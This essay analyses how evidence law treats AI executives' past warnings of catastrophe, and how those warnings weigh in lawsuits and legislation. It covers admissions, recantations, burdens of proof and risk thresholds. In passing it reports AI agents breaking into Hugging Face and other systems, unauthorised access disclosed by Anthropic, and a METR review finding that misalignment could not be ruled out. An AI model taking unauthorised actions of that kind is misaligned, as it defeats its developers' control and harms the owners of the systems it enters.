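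Evidence for the first step is strong. The Hugging Face attack and the unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed to investors support parts of the second and third steps, since AI systems did things that their developers didn't want and didn't promptly stop. These incidents were far less severe than extinction, and they didn't require the systems to want to harm humanity.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, provided more direct evidence in October 2026. Its "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report" examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing unintended ends. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's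 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic can point to an outside reviewer that agreed the risk was low. A plaintiff can reply that a safety case that depends on limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model, and that Anthropic intends to build more capable models. The plaintiff's argument seems stronger for the years ahead, but Anthropic's would matter more in a dispute about what its models could do in July.

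The review also supports some warnings much better than others. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and METR's finding that the company can't confidently rule out misalignment in weaker models makes that more credible. The finding lends much less support to his odds of extinction or to Amodei's 25 percent, because an inability to rule out misalignment is compatible with both a 1 percent and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. METR also assessed only one company's models at one time, partly from material the company supplied.

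## What a later softening or retraction does

Altman and Amodei have both at times sounded much calmer than they did in their famous warnings, and a company's lawyer would want a jury to know that. The lawyer could naturally answer an old quotation by saying that the executive no longer says such things. But the executive may have stopped because new evidence changed his mind, because he moved on to other subjects, or because an investor influenced him.

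### Admissions that bind and admissions a party can explain

An executive's warning is an evidentiary admission, which the party may contradict at trial. Altman can tell a jury that he has changed his mind or that he was exaggerating, and the jury can believe him, but retracting the warning doesn't keep it out of evidence. A judicial admission, by contrast, is a formal concession within a lawsuit. *A New Framework for Judicial Estoppel*, a law review article, defines it as a statement by a party or its lawyer that a court treats as conclusively settling a point, so nobody has to prove it.

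*Watch what you plead* (Traina, 2014), a guide for California trial lawyers, says parties usually bind themselves by admitting an allegation in their answer to a complaint, agreeing with the other side that a fact is true, admitting a fact in reply to a formal written request, or having a lawyer clearly concede it in court. Failing to deny an allegation can have the same effect.

The San Francisco plaintiffs could therefore send Anthropic a written request to admit that its technology might cause human extinction. Anthropic would almost certainly object to the request or deny the claim. If it admitted the claim, it would need the judge's permission to withdraw the admission. To get permission, it would have to show mistake, inadvertence or excusable neglect, and the judge would refuse if withdrawal would seriously harm the plaintiffs' case.

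Plaintiffs can't create a defendant's admission by writing it themselves. Traina quotes a 2013 remark by a California appeal court that a plaintiff could otherwise establish facts "by merely alleging them". So the plaintiffs' statement that the defendants "are not wrong" about the danger commits only the plaintiffs.

A lawyer who wants to hold an opponent to a concession must also raise it in time. In a Nevada case, a title insurer had paid about $37,000 because its agent missed a debt secured on a property. The agent would owe the insurer the whole loss if it had started its search from a forbidden kind of document. The agent's lawyers wrote in their trial brief that it had, but its witnesses testified otherwise. The insurer neither objected nor put the brief into evidence, and complained only after losing. It lost again in *American Title Insurance Company v. Lacelaw Corporation* (1988),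 where Judge Boochever held that a trial judge may treat a statement in a brief as an admission but doesn't have to.

Once a party amends a pleading, the old version no longer binds it but can still be evidence. Gibbons Law Alert's *Factual Allegations in Superceded Complaint Not Judicial Admissions* describes a suit against a bank in which the plaintiffs had to show they had pre-sold enough housing units. They left some awkward facts out of their amended complaint, and the trial judge held them to the first version. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed, but warned that the bank could use the first complaint to rebut a contrary claim. California courts also let a jury hear the old pleading, but the party that filed it must have a chance to explain the change. An executive's interview has roughly the same status from the start, as evidence that isn't binding.

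A pleading from one lawsuit can also be evidence in another, even when offered by someone who had no part in the first. This may help with Musk's old remarks, which don't count against xAI because he made them before it existed. Musk's 2024 federal complaint against OpenAI referred to his concern about the existential dangers of AI, and xAI joined the suit as a plaintiff in an amended complaint that November. If the amended complaint kept that language, someone suing xAI's successor could offer it as the company's own statement. The company could fairly reply that a lawyer was describing Musk's feelings, which would affect how much weight the statement gets.

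Judicial estoppel is a stricter doctrine. A judge may use it to stop a party that won with one position from taking the opposite position later, although *A New Framework for Judicial Estoppel* reports that courts have never agreed on its elements or even on whether it exists. It may be a problem for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company. They have reason to argue in the subscribers' antitrust suit that AI is so dangerous that developers must slow down together, and to argue in San Francisco that the same danger is speculative. If a judge ruled for them because of the danger, another judge might not let them deny it.

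### When a company offers its own reassurances

If an AI company quotes its chief executive's later reassurance to prove that AI is safe, the quote is hearsay, and only the company's opponent can use the party admission rule. The rule on statements against interest doesn't apply either, because the reassurance serves the company's interest. A later softening also can't change whether the original warning was against interest, since courts look at what the speaker stood to lose when giving the warning.

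OpenAI still has ways to put Altman's calmer remarks before a jury. The simplest is to call him as a witness and ask what he thinks now. He would answer under oath, and the plaintiff could question him too.

OpenAI could also offer a remark by Altman to show what he believed when he made it. If a plaintiff used the 2015 blog post to argue that Altman knew of a grave danger when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI could answer with something he had said six months before the release, because the issue would be what he believed, whether or not he was right. A sincere change of mind before the release would weaken a claim that he consciously disregarded the danger, but it wouldn't show that he had never thought of it.

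When a plaintiff uses an employee's or spokesperson's statement against a company, Federal Rule 806 also lets the company attack that person's credibility with any inconsistent statement the person made, before or afterwards. The jury may use a later remark to doubt the warning, but not as proof that AI is safe.

If Altman testifies reassuringly and the plaintiff accuses him of inventing his optimism for the lawsuit, OpenAI may also offer earlier remarks that match his testimony. Under *Tome v. United States* (1995), he must have made those remarks before the alleged motive to invent arose. His reassurances from 2023 predate all the 2026 suits. A plaintiff would reply that Altman already had a company to protect in 2023, so his motive also predates the suits.

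### What changed on 1 December

The amendment to Federal Rule 801(d)(1)(A) has made these disputes more important, because jurors may now treat an old interview that contradicts a witness's testimony as evidence of the danger, not just as a reason to distrust the witness. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the amendment by order, and Congress could have blocked it but seems to have let it take effect on 1 December 2026.

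Only one member of the committee that proposed the amendment voted against it, according to Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The committee thought that a witness who denies making the earlier statement has already helped the other side, often more than further questioning could.

Professor Colin Miller objected that a jury could convict a defendant solely on a statement the witness no longer stands by. The committee answered in its note that the rule "governs admissibility, not sufficiency". A judge can let the jury hear an abandoned warning and still decide it can't support a verdict on its own. Another commenter wanted judges to consider whether a lawyer had taken the old statement out of context, but the committee didn't add this to the text.

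The amendment allows reassurances into evidence as well as warnings. If Altman testified that superintelligence remains the greatest threat to humanity, a defendant could read back one of his more optimistic interviews, and the jury could treat it as evidence that the danger is small. Altman would be entitled to explain the earlier statement. But a judge must first find that the two statements are inconsistent, and "it could kill everyone" isn't clearly inconsistent with "I think it will go well".

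### Changing a sworn answer

Courts are much less patient with people who change sworn testimony. The leading California case is *D'Amico v. Board of Medical Examiners*, a unanimous 1974 decision by the state Supreme Court. Osteopaths were challenging the state's refusal to license new osteopaths. The medical board conceded points during discovery, when each side must answer the other's questions before trial, and then tried to dispute them in written declarations. The court decided that the declarations didn't create a factual dispute that needed a trial.

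A passage from that state supreme court opinion, repeated in the California Court of Appeal's *Gray v. Reeves*, gives the reason: "admissions against interest have a very high credibility value." The judges thought such admissions especially credible when they come from a procedure designed to elicit facts and not from "the normal course of human activities". For a chief executive, a conference interview is closer to the normal course of human activities, so the passage is weaker support for advocates who want to quote it about Altman or Amodei.

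Timing can make a change look worse. In *Pomeranz v. Abbott Laboratories* (California Court of Appeal, 1987), a woman suing a drug company waited from October 1982 until January 1985, when a motion that could end her case was pending, to alter her testimony. The court said the trial judge could reject the new version because the pressure of the motion had apparently prompted it.

But people can change sworn answers if they have a good reason. In *Scalf v. D. B. Log Homes* (2005), Butz wrote that a party's earlier admission prevails "absent a credible explanation", and that later courts had warned against reading the 1974 case too broadly. The law firm Severson & Werson describes an expert who testified that a worker hadn't been exposed to asbestos, because the worker wasn't there when others disturbed it. The expert later said the worker had been exposed, explaining that he hadn't previously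 considered whether people could stir settled fibres back into the air. The court gave the new opinion weight because he had said what he had overlooked.

Federal courts have a similar rule, called the sham affidavit rule, which the US Supreme Court discussed in *Cleveland v. Policy Management Systems Corp.* (1999). Carolyn Cleveland had a stroke, lost her job, and obtained disability benefits by saying she was unable to work. She then sued her former employer for discrimination, which required her to show she could do the job with reasonable help. The Court let her try to explain the difference, because the benefits agency doesn't consider what help an employer might provide, so her two claims could both be true. Her earlier claim was also a legal conclusion about her condition, and two such conclusions are easier to reconcile than two contradictory accounts of what happened.

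These cases will matter to AI companies when executives give depositions, which are sworn answers to lawyers' questions before trial. None of the cases governs an interview or a blog post. If Amodei testified at a deposition that the chance of catastrophe was 25 percent, Anthropic couldn't undo that testimony with a later declaration that he had meant 2 percent, unless he had a convincing reason. It could more easily rely on a declaration that he had since studied new evidence.

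Judges are also suspicious of witnesses who recant after a trial. New York's highest court wrote in *People v. Shilitano* (1916) that "there is no form of proof so unreliable as recanting testimony." Judges fear that friends of the convicted person have bribed or threatened the witness. But some recantations are true and have helped free wrongly convicted people.

The law takes the opposite approach to withdrawn guilty pleas. In *Kercheval v. United States* (1927), a man pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was sentenced to three years in prison. He said the prosecutor had promised to recommend three months and a fine. A judge let him withdraw the plea, but prosecutors told the jury about it at his trial. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because using the plea as evidence contradicted the decision to let him withdraw it. Federal Rule of Evidence 410 now generally excludes withdrawn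 guilty pleas in both civil and criminal cases, along with most of what a defendant says while negotiating with prosecutors.

An executive who softens a warning has much less claim to this protection. A defendant needs a judge's permission, and normally a good reason, to withdraw a plea, but an executive can withdraw a forecast without either, for example by saying something different on a podcast.

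### Altman, 2015 to 2026

Altman's public statements since the blog post of February 2015 have changed tone several times:

- January 2023. The bad case, he said, "is like lights out for all of us".
- 16 May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong" and asked for a licensing agency. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction.
- November 2023. Just before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and predicted that things would turn out very well.
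- September 2024. His essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. The only downside he specified was disruption to jobs.
- 8 May 2025. He told a different Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" for the United States to require government approval before companies release AI models.
- June 2025. He wrote that the world was close to building superintelligence and that so far this was "much less weird" than one might expect.
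- October 2025. Asked whether he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he answered "Yes."
- September 2026. He joined Amodei's call for developers to slow down together.

The collection that ControlAI publishes includes the remarks from January 2023, June 2025 and October 2025. Obsolete's December 2024 essay, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, quotes the November 2023 remark and discusses "The Intelligence Age". The essay presents Altman as playing down extinction as OpenAI approached profitability and he gained power. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but he has since moved back towards his old position.

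In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Altman didn't mention the threat he warned of in 2015 when he addressed Congress in 2023. The transcript is less clear. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators that employment wasn't Altman's worst fear and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

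Later in the hearing, Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". So he did raise the possibility of losing control of AI, though not of everyone dying. A senator who hadn't read the blog post could still have thought it was about jobs.

Altman's remark of November 2023 doesn't contradict his earlier post, though it sounds like a retraction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent doesn't think we are all going to go extinct, but may still consider AI the greatest threat. Altman gave no number on either occasion, so nobody can tell whether his estimate had fallen.

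His clearest reversal is about regulation. In 2023 he wanted a government agency to license the most capable systems, and in 2025 he told senators that requiring prior approval would be disastrous. A person could hold both views while believing throughout that AI might kill everyone, perhaps because they came to fear a Chinese lead more than American carelessness. But an advocate who cites his 2023 testimony in favour of licensing can expect opponents to cite his 2025 testimony in reply.

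### Amodei, 2017 to 2026

Amodei's record is steadier, and he has given more numbers:

- July 2017. He said he could see no reason in principle why an AI with general intelligence couldn't destroy humanity.
- July 2023. He told senators that within two or three years there was a substantial risk of AI helping many more people carry out large biological attacks.
- October 2023. He put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.
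- October 2024. In "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 14,000 words, he described how well things could go.
- September 2025. He gave his 25 percent estimate.
- January 2026. He wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".
- September 2026. He called for a joint slowdown, said he mostly agreed with Coxon, and said the industry had lied about the risks for too long.
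- November 2026. He proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous training.

The 2024 essay is the obvious candidate for a softening. According to Obsolete, he wrote it partly because of his reputation as a "doomer". But he also wrote in it that most people underestimate both how bad the risks and how good the benefits could be. Eleven months later he gave a figure at the top of his old range, so a lawyer would have trouble arguing that the essay was a retraction.

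In the autumn of 2026, his position hardened mainly on what to do about the danger. He had already described a serious danger a few years away in July 2023. By September 2026 he was saying that developers should slow down to reduce it, and that an extra year or two could make a large difference. This goes further than his earlier warnings because a listener can compare it with what Anthropic then does.

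### What each kind of change does to the first statement

When new evidence changes a forecaster's mind, the newer estimate should replace the older one as a guide to the danger. Averaging the two makes little sense, because the forecaster already used the old evidence to reach the new estimate. The old estimate still shows what the forecaster knew at the time. Later events can also add to a forecaster's credibility. Amodei's July 2023 forecast about biological weapons looks fairly good now that Anthropic has told investors that its best models have shown abilities that could help someone make them.

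Good evidence for a softer view is harder to find. Altman's observation in June 2025 that the world had been less weird than expected is some evidence, since a person who expected early chaos should have become less worried. But it is little evidence about superintelligence, which nobody had built. Obsolete similarly argues that ChatGPT mostly doing as its users ask is no reason to think that anyone could control a far more capable system.

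A later change of emphasis should change the first statement's weight very little. Courts treat an omission as inconsistent with an earlier statement only if the speaker would naturally have mentioned what was left out. An essay about AI's benefits can naturally omit extinction, especially when its author has discussed it elsewhere. Altman, however, left extinction out of his answer to a senator who had just quoted his sentence about humanity's existence. That omission is stronger evidence of inconsistency, but it may only show that he didn't want to discuss extinction in front of senators.

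A speaker can weaken an old statement far more by denying that it ever meant what people took it to mean. If the audience accepts the denial, they will conclude that the statement was never a warning of catastrophe and never deserved weight as one. Neither Altman nor Amodei seems to have plainly denied the meaning of his best-known warning. Blumenthal came close to doing so for Altman by suggesting that he had been thinking of jobs. The rest of the blog post rules out that reading, because in it Altman singled out superhuman AI for its power to kill everyone. Readers can test most such denials by reading more of the original source.

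A warning withdrawn under pressure remains about as credible as it was before. *Obsolete* describes the pressure that founders face from investors, lawyers, regulators and sometimes a parent company as their companies grow. The essay treats fear of regulation as perhaps the strongest pressure. Its author would bet that what the founders said a decade ago was close to what they thought. That seems right about their candour, and it matches the courts' preference for statements made before the speaker had a motive to invent. But the founders also knew much less a decade ago, so an old warning may be more honest than a recent reassurance and still be a worse forecast.

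Retracting a warning under pressure can slightly weaken the original statement, because a speaker who drops a warning when it becomes inconvenient may also have given it because it was convenient. How much it weakens the statement depends on whether the warning suited anyone when the speaker gave it. Altman's warning did him little harm and later helped him found OpenAI.

Pressure can push towards alarm too. When Amodei hardened his position in September 2026, Coxon's accusation was circulating widely and two of Anthropic's own research leaders had backed it. A chief executive who played down the danger that week would have had trouble with his staff. Amodei was also responding to new evidence, a summer of break-ins by AI systems, including some of Anthropic's own. Both the pressure and the evidence probably influenced him, but the statements alone don't show how much each contributed. An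 advocate who dismisses Altman's 2023 softening as commercially motivated should also ask how much pressure contributed to Amodei's hardening.

### What jurors do with a confession they should discount

Listeners who accept that they should give an old statement less weight may still fail to do so. Saul Kassin and Holly Sukel tested this in "Coerced Confessions and the Jury" (1997) by having mock jurors read the transcript of a murder trial. In one version, the defendant confessed to the police as soon as they questioned him. In another, he confessed while in pain, with his hands cuffed behind his back, as an officer waved a gun. A third version had no confession.

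The people who read about the gun mostly said that the confession was involuntary and hadn't affected their verdicts. But they convicted more often than the people whose transcript included no confession, even when the judge in the transcript had told them to disregard it.

If jurors treat warnings as they treat confessions, a company can't expect an explanation to undo the effect of "lights out for all of us". But a confession describes something the speaker should know about, and a forecast doesn't, so jurors may find it easier to discount a prediction about AI than a man's statement that he killed someone. Kassin and Sukel's defendant had also confessed under threat, so their experiment concerned statements that were unreliable from the start, rather than statements the speaker had changed his mind about.

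Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's "Sources of the Continued Influence Effect" (1994) studies something closer to an ordinary correction. People read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, though they did so less when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson.

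An executive who wants people to stop relying on an old forecast should therefore explain what changed. "I thought models would resist correction by now, and we tested forty of them and they didn't" would give listeners a reason for the change, which "I no longer think that" does not. Courts ask for a similar explanation from a witness who changes a sworn answer.

### Holding forecasters to old numbers

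Forecasters should change their estimates when they learn something, and one whose estimate never changes is probably not paying attention. If advocates treat every revision as an embarrassment, they penalise forecasters for updating, which is what makes their forecasts useful.

A lower number doesn't necessarily mean that the first one was wrong. Suppose an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent while waiting for the results of an important safety test. There is a one in four chance that the results will be bad, which would raise the estimate to 50 percent, and a three in four chance that they will be good, which would lower it to 10 percent. A quarter of 50 plus three-quarters of 10 is 20, so the original estimate was consistent, even though the executive would most likely soon announce a figure half as large.

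The same arithmetic can help identify changes that come from something other than evidence. A forecaster who expects to give a lower estimate next year should lower the current one today. So outsiders shouldn't be able to predict the direction of an honest forecaster's changes from facts unrelated to the danger, such as how close the company is to making a profit. If founders as a group become less worried as their companies grow, their revisions fail this test, even if each founder can plausibly explain the change.

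The pattern is mixed. Altman and Amodei both sounded more optimistic in 2024, as Obsolete points out, and both sounded more worried in 2026, when their companies were worth far more. Mark Zuckerberg moved in the opposite direction from most founders. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, but by April 2024 he would say only that nothing the field expected to build within a year was near that level of danger. Musk told a senator in March 2025 that the chance of annihilation was "20% likely, maybe 10%", according to ControlAI. He halved his estimate too quickly to be responding to evidence, which suggests that neither figure was precise.

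The case for letting forecasters update is strongest when they say what they used to think, what they think now, and what changed. Amodei has done this better than most, since his numbers are comparable and he has described some of the events that worried him. Altman is harder to defend on this basis. He may have become less afraid in 2023 and more afraid by 2025 for excellent reasons, but the best record of his current view is the single word "Yes", and he gave no estimate at either time.

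## How a policy argument differs from a trial

Legislators who learn that Altman still considers superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity have to decide what every developer may do from now on, including companies whose leaders have never warned anyone. They aren't deciding a lawsuit against OpenAI, so much of what makes an admission useful to a plaintiff is missing. But they can act on much less proof than a court can, and this may help advocates more than calling the warnings admissions does.

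### Who has to prove what

In a civil trial the plaintiff usually has the burden of proof, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. An executive's warning can help the plaintiff meet that burden, but it doesn't settle anything, as a judicial admission would, or shift the burden to the company. If the San Francisco plaintiffs proved only that Amodei had given his 25 percent estimate, and Anthropic called no witnesses, the judge could still rule for Anthropic.

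Many advocates want to make developers prove safety first. The Future of Life Institute's "Statement on Superintelligence" (October 2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely, along with strong public support. Under such a law, the developers would lose if nobody could prove anything either way. Advocates often argue that if even the executives say the technology could kill everyone, they should have to show that it won't. That may be a good moral argument, but the law of admissions doesn't support it.

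Courts do sometimes shift the burden of proof, for other reasons. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a man was hurt while operating a loader. The California Supreme Court decided that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer has most of the technical evidence. AI companies also have most of the evidence about their models, but a plaintiff can use this rule only after an injury.

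Legislatures can shift the burden of proof before anyone gets hurt. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and in 1962 it required them to prove that the drug worked. For dietary supplements, however, Congress put the burden on the government in 1994, requiring it to prove that a product is unsafe.

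Congress didn't need a confession from drug makers to pass the 1938 drug law, so advocates of AI regulation don't need one from AI executives. They do need to explain why AI should be regulated more like a drug than a vitamin pill. The best reasons are probably that developers can test their models more easily than outsiders can, and that some mistakes would be irreversible. An executive's warning supports the second reason if the executive is right, but only as ordinary evidence.

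### Companies that never warned anyone

A statute would bind Meta, universities, start-ups and companies that don't exist yet, even though none of them has conceded anything and Amodei's estimate isn't evidence against Meta. A law that applied only to companies whose leaders have warned of catastrophe would make no sense, and it might be unconstitutional, because Congress may not punish particular people or companies by statute.

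A policy argument is easier for advocates in one way, because they don't have to work out who spoke for which company. Coxon's posts are weak evidence against Anthropic in court because he had resigned, but a senator can take them as seriously as Hubinger's.

The policy setting also weakens the argument that the speakers went against their own interests. A company's warning is likely to hurt only that company when a plaintiff quotes it in court, but it may hurt competitors more when a legislator quotes it in support of a bill. The Supreme Court distrusted Reginald Harris's statement that the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson because Harris had little to lose by saying so. An executive who says that AI is too dangerous for anyone to build without a licence is in a somewhat similar position if he expects to get one.

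Trump and his adviser Sacks disagree about whether regulation would benefit the AI companies that ask for it. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Trump asked why AI leaders wanted rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Under the theory behind statements against interest, that risk is a reason to believe them, but Trump took it as a reason for suspicion. Sacks thinks that Anthropic asks for regulation because it would profit. They could both be right about the effect on the company only if they had different rules in mind.

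### The public is not an opponent

Courts admit a party's own words as a matter of fairness between opponents, since the party is in court and can explain them. Kelson (2017), in *Government Admissions and Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)*, quotes Edmund Morgan, who thought the rule made sense "only as a corollary of our adversary system of litigation".

Most people affected by an AI law didn't make the statements used to argue for it. A patient who might benefit from an AI-designed drug isn't responsible for what Altman told an interviewer in 2015. If a legislature delays the drug because of his remark, the fact that OpenAI had a chance to explain it does little to justify the delay to the patient. The legislature needs some reason to think Altman was right.

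American courts once had similar doubts about a litigant that represents the public. Before 1975, some judges refused to let criminal defendants use government employees' statements as admissions by the government. According to Kelson, these judges reasoned that the government was a disinterested representative of the public and that no individual could bind the sovereign. Kelson finds their reasons unpersuasive, and courts still disagree about whether the federal rules abolished that limit. But a prosecutor is trying to win a case, so the judges' doubts apply much better to the public in a debate over legislation, where nobody is seeking a judgment.

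For advocates, this is probably the most damaging difference. The party rule lets a plaintiff use a statement without showing that it is reliable, but the justification for that does not apply when the audience is a legislature. A legislature can partly compensate by questioning the speakers under oath. Congressional committees can subpoena executives, and lying to a committee is a crime. Still, senators usually get only a few minutes each, and Altman's 2023 exchange with Blumenthal suggests that a witness can easily use up that time on a different subject.

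### Facts about a company and facts about the world

Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, distinguished two kinds of facts in "An Approach to Problems of Evidence in the Administrative Process" (1942). Adjudicative facts concern the parties to a case, such as who did what, when, and with what intention. Legislative facts are general facts that help someone decide what the law or policy should be. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which is an adjudicative fact. Legislative facts include whether agents of that ability tend to escape from test environments and how large the risk of extinction is.

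Judges have to rely on legislative facts too, and they do so quite freely. Federal Rule 201 sets conditions for accepting an adjudicative fact without proof, mainly that nobody could reasonably dispute it. The drafters followed Davis and left legislative facts out of the rule. Their note gives the example of *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a wife testify against her husband when he objected. The justices thought such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. They had no proof of this, and plenty of people might have disputed it, but they needed some view of marriage to decide what the rule should be.

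Legislatures aren't bound by the hearsay rule. A committee can consider a newspaper's account of a podcast, or a blog post by someone who has since changed his mind. Courts rarely second-guess the laws that result. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, the Supreme Court wrote that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

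Courts require much better evidence when a law restricts speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. AI companies could argue that a law limiting what their models may tell people restricts speech. That argument seems weaker against a law on testing models or securing them against theft.

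Government agencies fall between courts and legislatures in how they treat evidence. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), Pedro Perales had applied for disability benefits after hurting his back. His own doctor testified that he was badly disabled, but several other doctors who had examined him submitted written reports that he wasn't, and none of them testified. The Supreme Court decided that the agency could rely on the reports to reject his claim, although they were hearsay, because the doctors had no stake in the outcome and Perales could have subpoenaed them. An agency that licensed AI models could presumably consider an executive's interview in the same way. But an executive who warns of human extinction is predicting something no one has observed, whereas the doctors were reporting on a patient they had examined.

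Looser rules also help the companies. Anthropic can quote its own reassurances in court only in limited circumstances, but it can hand them out to legislators. Because no judge excludes evidence in a legislature, one senator can read Altman's 2015 blog post aloud and the next can respond with his 2025 testimony against licensing.

According to the notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), the drafters considered letting judges admit hearsay whenever it seemed persuasive enough, but decided that this would give judges too much discretion and make trials hard to prepare for. Legislators already have that discretion, so they need to decide how much weight a warning deserves, and its admissibility hardly matters. They can also hear from people who have tested the models, so they have less need to rely on what executives said on stage.

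### Acting on a 5 percent chance

A civil plaintiff normally has to show that their account of the facts is more likely true than not. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained why in *In re Winship* (1970). In a suit over money, a mistake in the defendant's favour is generally no worse than a mistake in the plaintiff's favour, so the court should rule for whichever side is more likely to be right.

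The threshold for acting depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If failing to act on a real danger is *k* times as bad as acting on a false alarm, acting is the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 5 percent if ignoring a real danger is 19 times as bad. Criminal courts set a higher threshold because they treat a wrongful conviction as the worse mistake. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, as the old saying has it, a jury should convict only when it is at least about 91 percent sure of guilt.

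Suppose, for example, that there is a 5 percent chance that an AI disaster will kill a million people over the next decade. A proposed safety law would cost $40 billion and lower the chance to 4 percent, which would save 10,000 lives on average. If the government values preventing a death at $10 million, that benefit is worth $100 billion, which is more than the law costs, so the legislature should pass it. A plaintiff who had to prove that the disaster would happen would lose with the same evidence, and would still lose if the chance were 45 percent.

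The law would be worth passing if the chance of disaster were above 2 percent, so a legislator who starts at 1 percent should vote against it. A well-informed executive might put the chance of the same disaster at 25 percent. If the legislator gives both forecasts equal weight and averages the log-odds, the result is about 5.5 percent, and they should vote for the law. If the executive's forecast gets only one-fifth of the weight, the result is almost exactly 2 percent, and the law is a toss-up. A forecast that deserves little trust can therefore matter a lot to a legislature, even though it would make no difference to a court that requires a probability above 50 percent.

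This is the strongest point in the advocates' favour, and it doesn't depend on calling the warnings admissions. But it has limits, because a law can also prevent good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Suppose the $40 billion law also delayed, by three months, treatments that would save 60,000 lives a year. The delay would lead to 15,000 deaths, more than the law would prevent. Amodei's forecast about cures serves his company's interests, and his forecast about catastrophe may not. But a legislator who trusts the catastrophe forecast because Amodei is an expert has to explain why his expertise doesn't also cover cures.

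A low threshold also makes it easier for bad arguments to succeed. You can usually find someone to say that almost anything has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Courts have dealt with this problem when reviewing agency decisions. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington let the Environmental Protection Agency reduce the lead in petrol without proof that the lead had already harmed people. The judges reasoned that danger depends on the probability and severity of harm, so a small chance of something terrible can be enough to justify regulation.

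Four years later, the Supreme Court set aside a workplace limit on benzene because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not first found a significant risk. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the justices, said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be. The agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist, but not that any particular worker was more likely than not to die.

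The San Francisco plaintiffs could try to use that distinction by arguing that the companies are acting unlawfully by exposing the public to a 5 percent risk, and that plaintiffs need to prove only the risk. But judges usually want a threatened harm to be likely before they forbid something, and they have less freedom than a legislature to decide how much risk is too much. Law360 asked around October whether anyone can sue before disaster strikes if the risk is real, but a legislature can act without a lawsuit.

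### Whether quoting the warnings would silence people

The law sometimes protects useful behaviour by keeping evidence of it out of court. Under Federal Rule 407, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. The drafters gave two reasons in their note. First, people may repair something that wasn't defective, and it would be wrong to assume, as a Victorian judge put it, that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Second, and more important to the drafters, owners might put off repairs if a jury would hear about them.

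Rule 408 similarly protects offers to settle a dispute, and Rule 409 protects offers to pay an injured person's medical bills. Many states protect some apologies too. Under section 1160 of the California Evidence Code, if a driver tells an injured cyclist "I'm so sorry you're hurt", the cyclist's lawyer can't use those words to prove liability. If the driver adds "I wasn't looking", the lawyer can use that part.

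None of these rules covers an executive who tells a conference that AI might kill everyone. They might cover what a company does next, such as OpenAI's pause in training, which according to Bot Mutiny came after Florida asked for an injunction. Florida has a rule much like Rule 407, so its lawyers would have trouble using the pause to prove that OpenAI had been negligent. They could still cite it for another purpose, such as showing that a pause is feasible if OpenAI said it wasn't.

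An AI company could argue that courts and legislatures should extend the same protection to warnings. The companies that speak most frankly give their opponents the most to quote. In the San Francisco complaint, Zuckerberg's phrase "many important concerns" hurts Meta much less than Amodei's 25 percent estimate hurts Anthropic, and a lawyer advising both would tell Amodei to talk more like Zuckerberg. In October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predicted in *Behind the Curtain* that there would be countless court fights over AI "with a historic paper trail to tap", and executives can shorten that trail by writing less.

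So far they don't seem to have done so. Florida quoted Altman's old warnings against him in June, and in September he publicly supported a slowdown. The San Francisco plaintiffs quoted Amodei on 12 November, and he published another essay on the dangers of AI 18 days later. But six months is a short time, and chief executives' public statements may be a poor guide to what engineers will write in emails.

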